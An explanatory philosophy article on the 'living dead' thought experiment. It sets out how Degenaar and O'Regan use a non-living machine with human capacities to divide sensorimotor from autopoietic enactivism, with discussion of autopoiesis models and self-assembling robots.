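# The "living dead" thought experiment: human behaviour and sensing without self-producing organisation

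## Self-production, perceptual skill and two enactive theories of consciousness

The "living dead" is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind that bears on whether something has to be alive to be conscious. It concerns a system that can do and sense everything a human can but lacks the self-producing organisation of living things. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) used it in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism* to distinguish two theories of consciousness, one of which O'Regan, a psychologist of perception, had helped to found.

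Both theories belong to enactivism, a school of thought in philosophy and cognitive science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the term "enaction" goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Enactivists hold that perceiving, imagining and even abstract thinking are activities that unfold over time between an organism's body and its surroundings. Most of them therefore reject the standard picture in cognitive science, in which the brain builds an internal model of the world and computes with it. They agree much less about which bodily activities matter for consciousness. Some focus on the skills of perceiving, and others on the chemistry by which a living body keeps itself in existence.

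### Self-production

Autopoiesis is the technical name for that self-producing organisation. Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, wanted to know what all living things have in common. They ruled out vital forces from the start. They also thought biologists had focused so much on species, reproduction and evolution that they had lost sight of the individual organism as a unit.

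They answered by treating living things as machines in a broad sense. They use "organisation" for the relations that make a machine the kind of machine it is, and "structure" for the actual parts and relations in one specimen. They define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components, where those components (i) continuously regenerate, through their interactions, the network that produced them, and (ii) make the network a concrete unit in space by setting its boundary. Different materials can realise the same organisation, so the definition does not mention carbon or DNA, and an artificial system could in principle satisfy it.

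The standard example is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce the molecules that take part in further reactions, and some of the products form the membrane. The membrane, which depends on these reactions for its renewal, lets nutrients through and keeps the reacting molecules from dispersing. Matter constantly passes through the cell, so after some time little of the original material remains, yet it is still the same cell.

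Maturana and Varela contrast autopoietic, or self-producing, systems with cars and crystals. The processes in a running car don't produce its pistons or wheels. A factory made those, by processes that have nothing to do with how the car runs. A crystal is a unit because of the spatial arrangement of its parts, and it can remain one without any production. An autopoietic system's organisation consists in the production of its own parts, so if production stops, the system as such ceases to exist, even if the parts stay in place for a while.

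Their boldest claim is that every living system is autopoietic and every autopoietic physical system is alive. They accepted that people might therefore one day design a living thing. A biologist who defines life by reproduction and evolution will count different things as alive, so this is partly a proposal about how to use the word "living". Most enactivists have adopted the claim.

### Self-organisation, autonomy and adaptivity

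Autopoiesis is easily confused with self-organisation, which is far more common. *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (Wheeler, 2011) explains that a system organises itself when its components, following local rules without a central controller, interact to produce and maintain an orderly whole. Flocks of birds, foraging ants, certain chemical reactions and lasers all do this. A laser is not autopoietic, however, because it does not produce its own parts, such as its mirrors, and it is not considered alive.

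Organisational autonomy is a stricter notion and has little to do with independence or free choice. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, give three conditions for it. The system's processes must depend on one another for their generation and for their realisation as a network; they must constitute the system as a unit; and they must determine a range of possible interactions with the world. Every process in such a system needs other processes in the same system to enable it, a property enactivists call operational closure. The system still needs energy and matter from outside, and it exists under precarious conditions, meaning that its component processes would tend to run down if the network did not sustain them.

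A cell meets all of these conditions. Thompson and Stapleton also treat the nervous system, the immune system and an insect colony as candidates, although none of them produces a physical boundary around itself as a cell produces its membrane. Wheeler roughly equates autopoiesis with autonomy plus materiality, so an autopoietic system is an autonomous system that makes and maintains a material boundary. Every autopoietic system is then autonomous. It is less settled whether a system can be autonomous without being autopoietic, and Wheeler finds passages in Thompson's work that suggest each answer.

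Neither property explains why things can be better or worse for a system. An autopoietic system either continues or disintegrates, which gives only an all-or-nothing standard. Yet bacteria in water with more sugar on one side tumble about until they find a direction in which the sugar increases, and then swim that way. More sugar is better for them than less, long before their survival is at stake. To behave like this, a system must somehow register how it is doing relative to the limits of its survival and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another leading enactivist, called this capacity adaptivity and argued in 2005 that theorists had to add it to autopoiesis.

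Adaptive systems engage in sense-making, the activity through which things become better or worse for a system by its own standards. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium's metabolism works, not because of anything in the sugar molecule itself. Thompson and Stapleton regard cognition as grounded in sense-making and conclude that cognition requires adaptive autonomy, which happens to take an autopoietic form in bacteria.

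These concepts support the thesis of life–mind continuity, which Thompson developed in *Mind in Life* (2007). It holds that the organisation distinctive of mind is an enriched version of the organisation fundamental to life. It therefore implies that anything with a mind shares the basic organisation of living things. Whether anything with a mind must also be alive depends on what that shared organisation is. If it is autopoiesis, which Maturana and Varela equate with life, then everything with a mind is alive, but if it is adaptive autonomy, some things with minds may not be.

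### Perceiving as a skill

The other theory starts from a puzzle about vision. Even if neuroscientists found the place in the brain where an internal picture of the scene is active whenever a person sees, they would still have to explain why activity there comes with an experience, and why that experience is visual when other brain activity comes with experiences of sounds or smells. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) proposed dropping the idea that an internal picture generates the experience. They argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that what makes it seeing is the perceiver's mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensory stimulation changes with movement.

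Some of the rules depend on the sense organ. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts; when the body moves forward, the image expands; and when the eyes blink, it goes blank. Hearing follows different rules. Blinking changes nothing, turning the head alters the delay between the two ears, and walking towards a sound makes it louder without much change in pitch. O'Regan and Noë use these differences to explain how the senses differ, without supposing that some nerves carry an intrinsically visual quality. Other rules depend on the shape, size and colour of objects.

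Their example of a straight line shows how the idea works. When the eye rests on the middle of a long horizontal line, the line's image falls along an arc of the retina, and the corresponding activity in the visual cortex forms a band, thick in the middle and tapering towards the ends. When the eye moves up off the line, the image falls on a different arc, and the band in the cortex shrinks to a thin banana shape. On the traditional view, the brain must correct for this distortion, since the line still looks straight.

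Suppose instead that the eye moves along the line. A straight line, taken as infinitely long for simplicity, slides onto itself when it shifts along its own length, so its image falls on the same retinal receptors before and after the movement. If *R* is the set of stimulated receptors and *f* is whatever wiring turns stimulation into activity in the cortex, the movement leaves *R* unchanged, and therefore *f*(*R*) unchanged, for any *f*. Even if the optic nerve were scrambled and the retina corrugated, movement along the line would not change the activity in the cortex. This absence of change is a mark of straightness that does not depend on the brain's code, so a perceiver attuned to it can pick out straight lines without first assembling a corrected picture of them.

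This mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface deforms as the eyes move over it, but people with new prescription glasses notice for a while that something is off when they move their heads. The perceiver must also be using the mastery at the time. A person has stored the rules for countless objects, but only the rules in current use make up what that person sees.

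A fairly simple machine can do this much. When a guided missile turns left, the image of its target shifts to the right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. The guidance system has to adjust to such changes to stay on course, so in O'Regan and Noë's terms it is tuned to the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking aeroplanes. Degenaar and O'Regan say that it has sensing capacities, meaning that it can be attuned to its environment through the ways movement changes sensory stimulation. They count these capacities as objective properties, which show in behaviour, and having them does not imply having any experience.

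Perceptual capacities are sensing capacities that a perceiver can use in a broad range of situations and express in a broad range of behaviour. Someone who sees the colour of a cup can point to the cup, name the colour, or pick out another cup to match. The missile has one task and one kind of response. Degenaar and O'Regan concede that there may be no precise line between perceivers and other systems. They leave consciousness out of the definition so that people who disagree about consciousness can still agree on who has perceptual capacities.

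Even these fall short of consciousness. O'Regan and Noë describe a driver deep in conversation, who steers and brakes in response to the traffic without noticing that the car ahead is red. The driver becomes visually aware of the colour when they think about it, mention it or let it affect a decision. On this account, awareness adds the use of perceptual mastery in thought and planning, and O'Regan and Noë remark in passing that the same would be true of a machine. Degenaar and O'Regan likewise say that full consciousness requires that the perceiver be able to use this sensitivity to the environment in planning, in thought and, for typical human adults, in verbal report. They allow that consciousness comes in degrees. They also limit their subject to perceptual consciousness, the experience of the environment through sight, hearing, touch and the other senses, and leave aside thought, emotion,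 hunger and pain.

### Two enactive theories and what divides them

Hardly anyone would be persuaded that the missile was conscious if it could also report its target aloud. Degenaar and O'Regan see two candidates for what is still missing. The first is more perceptual capacities and more ways to express them. Intelligence seems to work like that, since a machine with a single skill does not count as intelligent, but flexible command of many skills may be all that intelligence requires. The second is a different kind of thing, such as the self-production of living things, which does not express any sensing capacity. Each candidate gives a theory of consciousness, and Degenaar and O'Regan define the two theories so that they exclude each other.

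*Sensorimotor enactivism* is the view that perceptual consciousness can be understood entirely in terms of perceptual interactions and their expression in behaviour. On this view, autopoietic processes matter to perceptual experience only in so far as they affect perceptual capacities and the behaviour that expresses them.

*Autopoietic enactivism* is the view that conscious experience is necessarily and constitutively tied to autopoiesis, or to what Degenaar and O'Regan call "associated background capacities". On this view, an account of perceptual consciousness must include non-perceptual factors, and a system without autopoiesis is not a conscious perceiver, whatever it can sense and do.

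The key word in the second definition is “constitutive”. A constitutive condition is part of what a thing is, whereas an enabling condition is needed to bring the thing about. Degenaar and O’Regan illustrate the difference with a stone bridge. A certain type of bridge may be impossible to build without a scaffold, but the scaffold is not part of the bridge, which stands without it once finished. Sensorimotor enactivists can accept that life is an enabling condition for perceptual consciousness. Perhaps only organisms that feed and maintain themselves ever develop rich perceptual capacities, and perhaps they need a metabolism for as long as they have those capacities, as a bridge might need a permanent prop. Even then, an explanation of what perceptual consciousness consists in would not have to mention life. Autopoietic enactivists make the stronger claim that self-production belongs in that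 explanation. Evidence that every conscious being so far has been alive fits both views equally well.

"Constitute" also has a material sense, in which bronze constitutes a statue. That sense is not at issue here, because neither side denies that human perceivers consist of living cells.

Degenaar and O'Regan present the dispute as one about whether consciousness depends only on perceptual interactions with the environment or on metabolic ones as well. Self-production involves such interactions, since an organism stays alive by taking in food and getting rid of waste, so the two sides are not divided over whether consciousness lies in outward behaviour or in hidden inner processes. Degenaar and O'Regan propose to treat sensorimotor enactivism as the default, because it appeals to fewer processes, and to ask what autopoietic enactivism can explain that it cannot. This is reasonable, but appealing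 to fewer processes is an advantage only if those processes are enough to explain consciousness, and an autopoietic enactivist denies that they are.

The name “autopoietic enactivism” is disputed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson is among those who have contested it, because he and his colleagues have added so much to the original idea of autopoiesis, and the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran prefers “autonomist enactivism”. The definition also doesn't fit well anyone who thinks consciousness requires adaptive autonomy rather than autopoiesis as such, which is Thompson and Stapleton's view of cognition. The phrase “associated background capacities” seems to allow for this position, but Degenaar and O’Regan go on to say that, on the autopoietic view, there is no conscious perceiver without autopoiesis. From here on, the term has their stricter meaning.

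David Chalmers's zombie thought experiment does not help to decide between the two theories, because enactivists of both kinds reject it. The zombie is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience, and Chalmers used it to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts. For a sensorimotor enactivist, perceptual consciousness consists only in having and exercising perceptual capacities, and the duplicate has the same capacities as the original and exercises them in the same way. For an autopoietic enactivist, the duplicate also metabolises and maintains itself as the original does, so it lacks nothing that experience requires. Thompson finds it incomprehensible that a duplicate alike in every structural, functional and behavioural detail should fail to be conscious. The enactivists' rejection of the zombie follows from what they already take consciousness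 to be, so it will not move a reader who finds the zombie conceivable.

Neither theory requires complete duplication. Degenaar and O'Regan imagine a copy of a person that is exact except that its toenails do not grow, and nobody would doubt for that reason that the copy can see. The two theories disagree about a copy that keeps every perceptual capacity but has no self-production at all.

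## The thought experiment and the dilemma it sets

A guided missile does not help anyone choose between the two theories, because each has its own explanation of why the missile has no experience. Thompson argues in *Mind in Life* that the missile has no genuine sensorimotor knowledge because it does not produce and maintain itself, and that an observer merely attributes such knowledge to it. A sensorimotor enactivist points instead to the fact that the missile has only one of the many perceptual skills that people have. Noë, O'Regan's co-author on the sensorimotor account, can accept both explanations in the missile's case, and he has offered both kinds in a single book. Degenaar and O'Regan quote him as suggesting that robots lack the unity of living beings, and also as finding no compelling reason to attribute experience where a sensorimotor repertoire is "rigid and simple".

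Comparing missiles with people is also unfair, since people can do much more. Degenaar and O'Regan therefore imagine two extreme systems, a machine that has our capacities but is not alive and a living thing that has only a missile's capacities.

### A machine like us and a living missile

The machine can walk, talk and respond to its surroundings, and it reflects on what it calls its experiences. It treats people differently depending on their emotional state, and it shows the behaviour that goes with emotion and motivation in humans. It writes papers on the mystery of its own consciousness. But it runs on batteries instead of food, and because it does not produce its own parts, it eventually breaks down from wear and tear.

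Observers could tell the machine's conscious responses from its unconscious ones by its behaviour, much as they do with people, and this matters more to the argument than the papers do. Sometimes the machine would respond to a thing without being able to mention it or plan around it, like the driver who brakes for a red car without noticing its colour. At other times it would mention the thing and plan around it. Sensorimotor enactivists distinguish conscious from unconscious perception in this way, so the machine has everything they look for in a conscious perceiver.

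The machine lacks autopoiesis because nothing it does makes or renews its parts. The batteries are not essential, since a machine that burned sugar for power but got all its parts from a factory would also lack autopoiesis.

The living missile has the sensing capacities of a guided missile, plus a basic metabolism. Degenaar and O'Regan suggest picturing either a living thing artificially restricted to one skill or a one-skill robot with life built into it. They require that the guidance be properly integrated with the organism's self-production, which rules out a bacterium that merely rides along in a missile. They therefore suppose that the artificial part provides nutrients only when the guidance succeeds, and that the system has had some time to develop under this arrangement. Tracking aeroplanes then keeps the living missile alive, as swimming towards sugar keeps a bacterium alive.

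Degenaar and O'Regan do not claim that either system is possible, and they expect readers to be especially suspicious of the machine. They say that if both were possible, a sensorimotor enactivist would have to count the machine as conscious and the living missile as not conscious, and an autopoietic enactivist would have to say the opposite. They are right about the machine, but it is less clear that an autopoietic enactivist would have to count the living missile as conscious.

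### From the living dead to behavioural zombies

The term "living dead" comes from a footnote to this discussion, in which Degenaar and O'Regan restate the contrast "in the b-movie style familiar in the philosophy of mind". They define zombies as systems that exercise the full range of our behavioural and sensing capacities but lack conscious experience, and the living dead as systems that exercise the same range but lack autopoiesis. The battery-powered machine is the obvious example of the living dead, although the main text describes it as sharing a very large range of our capacities, not explicitly all of them.

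The living dead are behavioural zombies, which may differ from us physically in any way that leaves their capacities intact. An enactivist who finds Chalmers's physical duplicate incomprehensible has therefore not yet ruled them out. Their definition does not specify whether they have experience, and the two theories disagree about this.

The footnote gives the argument in one sentence. To spell it out, let B stand for exercising the full range of our behavioural and sensing capacities, A for autopoiesis and C for conscious experience.

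1. C requires A: nothing could be conscious without being autopoietic.
2. B without A is possible: there could be living dead.
3. Therefore, B without C is possible: there could be behavioural zombies.

In modal logic, where □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly", □(C → A) and ◇(B ∧ ¬A) together entail ◇(B ∧ ¬C). Any possible living dead system has B but lacks A. By the first premise, whatever lacks A also lacks C, so such a system would do and sense everything that we do but have no experience.

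The necessity in the first premise must be at least as strong as the possibility in the second. If C required A only as a matter of natural law, a living dead system that was merely logically possible might be an exception to that law, and the conclusion would not follow. Autopoietic enactivism meets this condition as Degenaar and O'Regan define it, because they take it to claim that autopoiesis is logically necessary for perceptual consciousness.

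The dilemma comes from running the argument in reverse. Suppose an autopoietic enactivist holds that behavioural zombies are impossible, so that B requires C. On this theory C requires A, so B must also require A, which means that nothing could do and sense everything we do unless it produced itself. An autopoietic enactivist must therefore either accept that behavioural zombies are possible, which may or may not be a serious problem, or deny that the living dead are possible. Denying this adds a claim about what machines could ever do to a theory about what consciousness consists in. Nothing in the definition of autopoiesis supports that claim, so it needs a separate argument.

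Denying that the living dead are possible does not rule out every behavioural zombie, a point that Degenaar and O'Regan do not make. If B requires A, then everything with our full range of capacities is alive, but it may not all be conscious. A living organism that behaved exactly as we do and felt nothing would be a behavioural zombie, and it would be consistent with both "C requires A" and "B requires A". To exclude it, the autopoietic enactivist must add that A and B together are enough for C. That is plausible, but it does not follow from Thompson's rejection of the physical duplicate, because this organism might be built differently from us.

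Sensorimotor enactivists rule out behavioural zombies whether or not the living dead are possible. A system with B exercises all our perceptual capacities and expresses them as we do, and on their view perceptual consciousness is nothing more than this. B is therefore enough for C, whatever the system is made of and however it keeps going. If the living dead are possible, they are conscious, so they are not zombies. If they are impossible, everything with B is alive, but it is still conscious because of its capacities, not its metabolism. Degenaar and O'Regan call the idea of a behavioural zombie nonsensical but regard the possibility of the living dead as an empirical issue.

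This is an advantage for sensorimotor enactivism only if its account of consciousness is right. Someone who thinks the battery-powered machine might feel nothing already doubts that B is enough for C. The argument does show that three claims cannot all be true: that C requires A, that B without A is possible, and that B without C is impossible. Sensorimotor enactivists reject the first claim and can keep the other two, while autopoietic enactivists accept the first and must give up one of the others.

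An autopoietic enactivist can also say what the living dead would lack. Thompson (2005), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, describes three kinds of bodily activity in human mental life: self-regulation, sensorimotor coupling with the world, and interaction with other people. The living dead would perceive, act and hold conversations, as far as anyone could tell from their behaviour. They would lack the self-regulation of a living body, which Thompson calls "essential to being alive and sentient" and which shows in hunger, fatigue and the difference between being awake and asleep. He also objects that O'Regan and his colleagues pay too little attention to the autonomous self that has the experiences. These points explain why someone might accept the first premise, but they do not establish that a system without such self-regulation could have no perceptual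 experience.

### The verdicts on four systems

The two imagined systems, together with an ordinary human and an ordinary missile, cover all four combinations of having or lacking A and B. The table includes two versions of autopoietic enactivism. Degenaar and O'Regan define it as the view that autopoiesis is necessary for consciousness, while a stronger version holds that it is also sufficient. "Open" means that the claim does not settle whether the system is conscious.

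| System | Full range of our capacities (B) | Autopoiesis (A) | Sensorimotor enactivism | Autopoietic enactivism: A is necessary | Autopoietic enactivism: A is necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes | Conscious | Open | Conscious |
| Living dead | Yes | No | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Living missile | No | Yes | Not conscious | Open | Conscious |
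| Ordinary missile | No | No | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Sensorimotor enactivism implies the same verdict about consciousness for both missiles, because they have the same sensing capacities. The same reasoning applies to the human and the living dead. If two systems have the same capacities, it makes no difference whether either is alive. The verdict may be less clear-cut for systems in between, since Degenaar and O'Regan allow that consciousness comes in degrees.

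The entry for humans is "open" because the claim that consciousness requires autopoiesis does not imply that people are conscious, though no autopoietic enactivist doubts that they are. The claim only rules out systems that are not autopoietic. A full theory of consciousness would also have to explain which of the remaining systems are conscious and why.

The claim that humans are autopoietic also needs a qualification. Thompson's *Reply to Commentaries* (2011) leaves open whether a many-celled organism is itself autopoietic, as a single cell is, or is instead an autonomous system that depends on the autopoiesis of its cells. If the latter is true, a strict reading of "C requires A" would imply that no human being is conscious, which nobody wants. Autopoietic enactivists can avoid this by letting A cover organisms whose cells are autopoietic, which clearly includes humans.

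### Whether the living missile must be conscious

Degenaar and O'Regan write that autopoietic enactivists would have to attribute experience to the living missile. This does not follow from the view as Degenaar and O'Regan define it, because they define it as the claim that consciousness requires autopoiesis, which leaves open whether everything with autopoiesis is conscious.

Autopoiesis is supposed to be a constitutive condition, part of what consciousness is, but a constitutive condition need not be sufficient. Having four equal sides is part of what it is to be a square, yet a shape with four equal sides is not a square unless it also has right angles. Similarly, an autopoietic enactivist could hold that consciousness consists in self-production together with a rich range of perceptual capacities, and so agree with the sensorimotor enactivist that the living missile has no experience.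 This position fits Degenaar and O'Regan's remark elsewhere that, on the autopoietic view, sensing capacities are relevant to consciousness only when they belong to an autopoietic system.

The verdict that Degenaar and O'Regan report requires the further premise that autopoiesis is sufficient for consciousness, at least when an organism's sensing is integrated with its metabolism. They imagine an autopoietic enactivist who insists that the unity or metabolism of living things provides for consciousness by itself, but the philosophers they quote make weaker claims. Thompson calls autopoiesis a condition of possibility for the emergence of an inner life, which makes it a necessary condition. Noë speculates that living beings are potentially conscious just by being alive, which leaves open whether they are all actually conscious.

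The thesis of life–mind continuity comes closer to making life sufficient for experience. Replying to Degenaar and O'Regan in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*, Netland (2022) explains that the thesis covers experience as well as organisation and behaviour. Some of the concepts philosophers use to describe human experience are therefore supposed to apply, at least to some extent, to even the simplest organisms. So it is understandable that Degenaar and O'Regan expected their opponents to find experience in the living missile. But "to some extent" could mean that such an organism has a point of view only in the sense that some things are good for it and others bad.

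In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), Thompson identifies a gap between responding to value and feeling it. The living missile illustrates this gap. It needs successful guidance to get nutrients, so losing sight of its target is bad for it, and it turns to bring the target back into view. It therefore responds to something that matters for its survival, but the enactive account of sense-making does not settle whether losing the target feels like anything. A critic who claims that autopoietic enactivists are committed to the view that the living missile is conscious must first supply the missing argument that responding to value involves feeling it.

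Even if all living things felt something, the living missile might feel only something like hunger and have no visual experience of an aeroplane. Degenaar and O'Regan set hunger aside when they limited their subject to perceptual consciousness. Thompson also acknowledges problems with an earlier step, the claim that autopoiesis is sufficient for life. The living missile avoids these problems only because it is stipulated to be alive. Someone arguing from autopoiesis to perceptual experience has to get from self-production to life, from life to feeling, and from feeling to the experience of things in the environment.

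This leaves the dilemma intact, because the dilemma uses only the claim that C requires A. But it weakens a broader conclusion that Degenaar and O'Regan draw from the two cases together, that the intuitive connection between life and perceptual consciousness breaks down. They observe that the life in the living missile might be no more than that of a bacterium, and that there is no more reason to ascribe perceptual consciousness to the whole system than to ascribe consciousness to the bacterium. This is a good point against the view that life is enough for perceptual consciousness. Someone who thinks life is only necessary can accept it, and then disagrees with the sensorimotor enactivist about only one of the four systems, the living dead.

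### Adaptive autonomy instead of autopoiesis

Netland objects to the first premise. He argues that Degenaar and O'Regan have misdescribed their opponents, who hold that perception requires adaptive autonomy, not the chemical self-production of cells. He thinks autonomy also exists at the level of habits. Lighting a cigarette does nothing for a smoker's survival, but it requires a series of movements in the right order, and doing it successfully helps sustain the person's identity as a smoker. According to Netland, leading enactivists leave it open whether a system needs autopoiesis even as an enabling condition for adaptive autonomy.

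On this view, a living dead system might be conscious if its habits of perceiving and acting formed an autonomous network of the right kind. The original argument then fails, because lacking autopoiesis no longer implies lacking consciousness. But a parallel argument still applies. If consciousness requires adaptive autonomy, and a system could have our full range of capacities without adaptive autonomy, then a system could have those capacities without being conscious. The example must now lack adaptive autonomy, which is a stronger condition than lacking autopoiesis. An enactivist who holds this view must either accept that such a system would be a behavioural zombie or deny that it could exist.

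Netland considers a non-biological system that behaves exactly like a perceiver. He argues that mimicking perceptual behaviour is not enough for perception, because acting a certain way as a result of being designed to imitate an organism differs from acting that way because one's existence is at stake. He concedes that if an artificial system consistently displayed the structure of perception over a long period, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceives. But he argues that such a system would also meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy, so the case would not favour the sensorimotor theory over his own.

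This reply would avoid the dilemma if it showed that B requires D, but it does not quite show that. A system can meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy without being autonomous, because autonomy also depends on whether the system's processes sustain one another and would run down on their own. The battery-powered machine might protect itself for years as if its existence were at stake, although its motors and circuits would survive if someone switched it off and stored it. If such behaviour is enough to make the machine adaptively autonomous, Netland will find it hard to disagree with the sensorimotor enactivist about whether it perceives. If the behaviour is not enough, he has not ruled out B without D, and his theory implies that the machine would be a behavioural zombie.

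## What a system must lack to count as non-living

The battery-powered machine clearly lacks autopoiesis, but it is not obvious that a robot does if it repairs itself, absorbs material from its surroundings or has living cells inside it. This uncertainty matters because an autopoietic enactivist can escape the dilemma by arguing that any machine able to do everything we do would be autopoietic.

Autopoiesis is also only one account of what makes a system alive. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson lists it beside two other theories of the minimal organisation of life, Robert Rosen's metabolism-repair systems and Tibor Gánti's chemoton. A system could therefore lack autopoiesis and still count as alive on another theory. It would still belong to the living dead, however "alive" is defined, because the dilemma is about whether consciousness requires autopoiesis.

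### How to tell whether a system is autopoietic

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, gave a six-point key for deciding whether something is autopoietic. Half of the points are preliminaries: one must be able to identify the system's boundary, describe its parts, and explain how the parts interact by their own properties. The other three concern the boundary and production:

- The parts of the boundary must hold it in place through their interactions with one another. Otherwise the boundary is only a line that an observer has drawn.
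- The system must produce those parts, either by transforming parts it made earlier or by transforming or joining material that has come in from outside.
- It must produce all its other parts in the same way, except for any permanent part that it needs in order to produce the others.

The exception covers the catalyst in a simple computer model that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published with the key. Many substrate particles and a few catalysts move at random on a square grid. When two substrate particles lie next to a catalyst, they combine into a link. Links join into chains, and a chain sometimes closes around a catalyst. Substrate can pass through the closed chain, but the catalyst and loose links cannot, so new links collect inside and fill the gaps left by links in the chain that decay. A lasting enclosure forms only if a link's chance of decaying is below about one in a hundred per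 time step. Nothing in the system makes the catalyst, yet they count the system as autopoietic.

If everything stopped while the chain was closed, the pieces would keep their positions, but on this account they would form a crystal and no longer be an autopoietic system. By the same rule, a frozen embryo, whose reactions have practically stopped, is not autopoietic until it thaws.

The running simulation has been called autopoietic in its own space of grid squares, but it is not alive by Maturana and Varela's definition, which equates life with autopoiesis in physical systems only. The computer is not autopoietic either, because its circuits are made in a factory, whatever program it runs. A machine with a simulated cell in its software could therefore still be one of the living dead.

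Varela later gave a definition limited to chemistry, which Thompson adopted in *Mind in Life*. *The embodied transcendental* (Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni, 2013) reports that under this definition, a network of chemical reactions must regenerate at least some of the system's components, and the system must have a semipermeable boundary produced by reactions inside it. No robot of steel and plastic could meet this definition, however well it maintained itself. But this settles the hard cases too easily, because the original definition was neutral about materials. It is fairer to ask whether each system makes its components, makes its boundary, exists as a material thing, and depends on continual activity.

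### Bourgine and Stewart's model

In the 1974 model, the catalyst is permanent. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart devised a model that needs no permanent part, in a 2004 paper that shares the title *Autopoiesis and Cognition* with Maturana and Varela's book. They modelled a closed three-dimensional structure resembling a micelle, a tiny cluster of soap-like molecules. Khachouf and colleagues describe how it works:

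1. Molecules of a single substance, A, pass through the membrane from outside.
2. Pairs of them combine in the reaction A + A → B. The components of the membrane, called C, catalyse this reaction.
3. The C components gradually decay into D, which escapes into the surroundings, and each loss leaves a hole in the membrane.
4. When a B molecule touches the edge of a hole, it turns into a C and helps to close the hole.

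The membrane therefore helps make the material that repairs it. Whether the structure lasts depends on how fast C forms compared with how fast it decays. Suppose, for simplicity, that every C has the same chance *k* of decaying in a unit of time. If the membrane contains *c* of them, about *kc* decay per unit of time, and repair must add about as many to keep the membrane whole. But repair uses B, and B forms with the help of C. A membrane full of holes has lost many of its catalysts, so it makes less repair material just when it has more holes to fill. Once the holes pass a threshold in number and size, the structure collapses.

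Bourgine and Stewart describe an autopoietic system as a random dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes by rules that include chance, defined only within its own organised domain. An engineer can describe a car with a dead engine as a car in a bad state, but after an autopoietic system's membrane collapses, there is no system left for the equations to describe. The definition therefore expresses mathematically the system's dependence on continual activity.

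They used the model to question Maturana and Varela's view that living and cognition are the same thing. They define a system as cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger specific actions that help keep it viable. The arrival of A might count as a sensory input, but the structure only carries on its chemistry in response, so it is autopoietic without being cognitive. Their definitions also allow a system to be cognitive without being autopoietic. A robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to qualify.

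The vacuum cleaner can do far less than a machine that can hold a conversation. Bourgine and Stewart's definitions separate autopoiesis from a very simple kind of cognition, but they do not show that a system could have all human capacities without autopoiesis.

Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi reached a similar conclusion from chemistry. Their example, as Khachouf and colleagues recount it, is a liposome, a small vesicle with a fatty membrane. A precursor in the surrounding water binds to the membrane and splits into more membrane molecules, so the liposome grows and eventually divides. Bitbol and Luisi count it as autopoietic but not cognitive, because it has no metabolic network to select useful substances and expel waste. Khachouf and colleagues similarly note that the membrane of Bourgine and Stewart's structure has no receptors or gates to select the substance it needs.

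Thompson replied that the disagreement may be about words. If autopoiesis requires a complex metabolic network, these systems are only forerunners of autopoietic ones, and life, autopoiesis and cognition can still coincide. But this reply has an awkward effect on the dilemma, because a stricter definition of autopoiesis excludes more machines and so makes it easier to find candidates for the living dead.

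### Human bodies and robots with living cells

A human body is clearly material, and it starts to decay soon after its activity stops. The dispute is about whether the body as a whole produces its own components and boundary. A liver cell makes its own proteins and membrane, and it comes from the division of an earlier cell, so one can argue that the cells do all the producing and the body is a very well-organised colony of them. But no liver cell survives for long without the oxygen and nutrients that other organs supply, and the deeper layers of the skin continually renew the surface that separates the body from its surroundings. The body makes both its components and its boundary if its components are cells, and if cells produced with the help of the rest of the body count as its products. It makes neither if the producer must be a single network of reactions inside its own membrane.

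Wheeler suggests that Thompson need not settle whether a body is itself strictly autopoietic, because it could inherit its purposes from its autopoietic cells even if it is not. Allowing anything built from autopoietic cells to meet the requirement for consciousness also correctly includes humans, but it creates a problem with machines.

A system can contain autopoietic cells without being autopoietic itself. Suppose an engineer replaces the motors in the battery-powered machine's legs with strips of living muscle. Each muscle cell makes its own components and membrane, and dies if its chemistry stops. The machine as a whole does not make its circuits or casing, and most of it would survive a long time in storage, so it still counts as one of the living dead. If containing autopoietic cells were enough, a bus full of passengers would also be autopoietic.

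One could require the living material to be in the right place. Wheeler considers the suggestion that any system with its own perspective on the world must have autopoietic material "at the centre", and he notes that this phrase would need explaining. Leg muscles are presumably not at the centre, but living neurons that controlled the whole machine might be, although they would not produce its limbs or casing either.

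This last case is difficult for a strict autopoietic enactivist. In it, surgeons replace a person's organs and limbs one by one with artificial devices until only a living brain remains. The resulting system no longer makes most of its parts or its outer boundary, but few people would conclude from this that the patient had lost consciousness. An autopoietic enactivist therefore has good reason to accept that living neurons at the centre are enough. Wheeler doubts that autopoietic material matters even in this case. He argues that if organisms' building blocks were autonomous but not autopoietic, they could support cognition just as well.

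The thought experiment does not depend on resolving any of this, because Degenaar and O'Regan's machine has no living parts, and anyone constructing an example of the living dead can leave such parts out.

### Robots that absorb and shed parts

Some existing machines take in new parts from their surroundings, as an organism takes in food. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from Truss Links, which are bar-shaped modules that can extend and that carry their own batteries, motors and magnetic connectors. The paper sets two conditions for robot metabolism. The robot must grow on its own, with no active physical help except from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robots or robot parts.

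In the main experiment, six separate links crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle joined the star to make a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5 per cent faster on a ten-degree slope.

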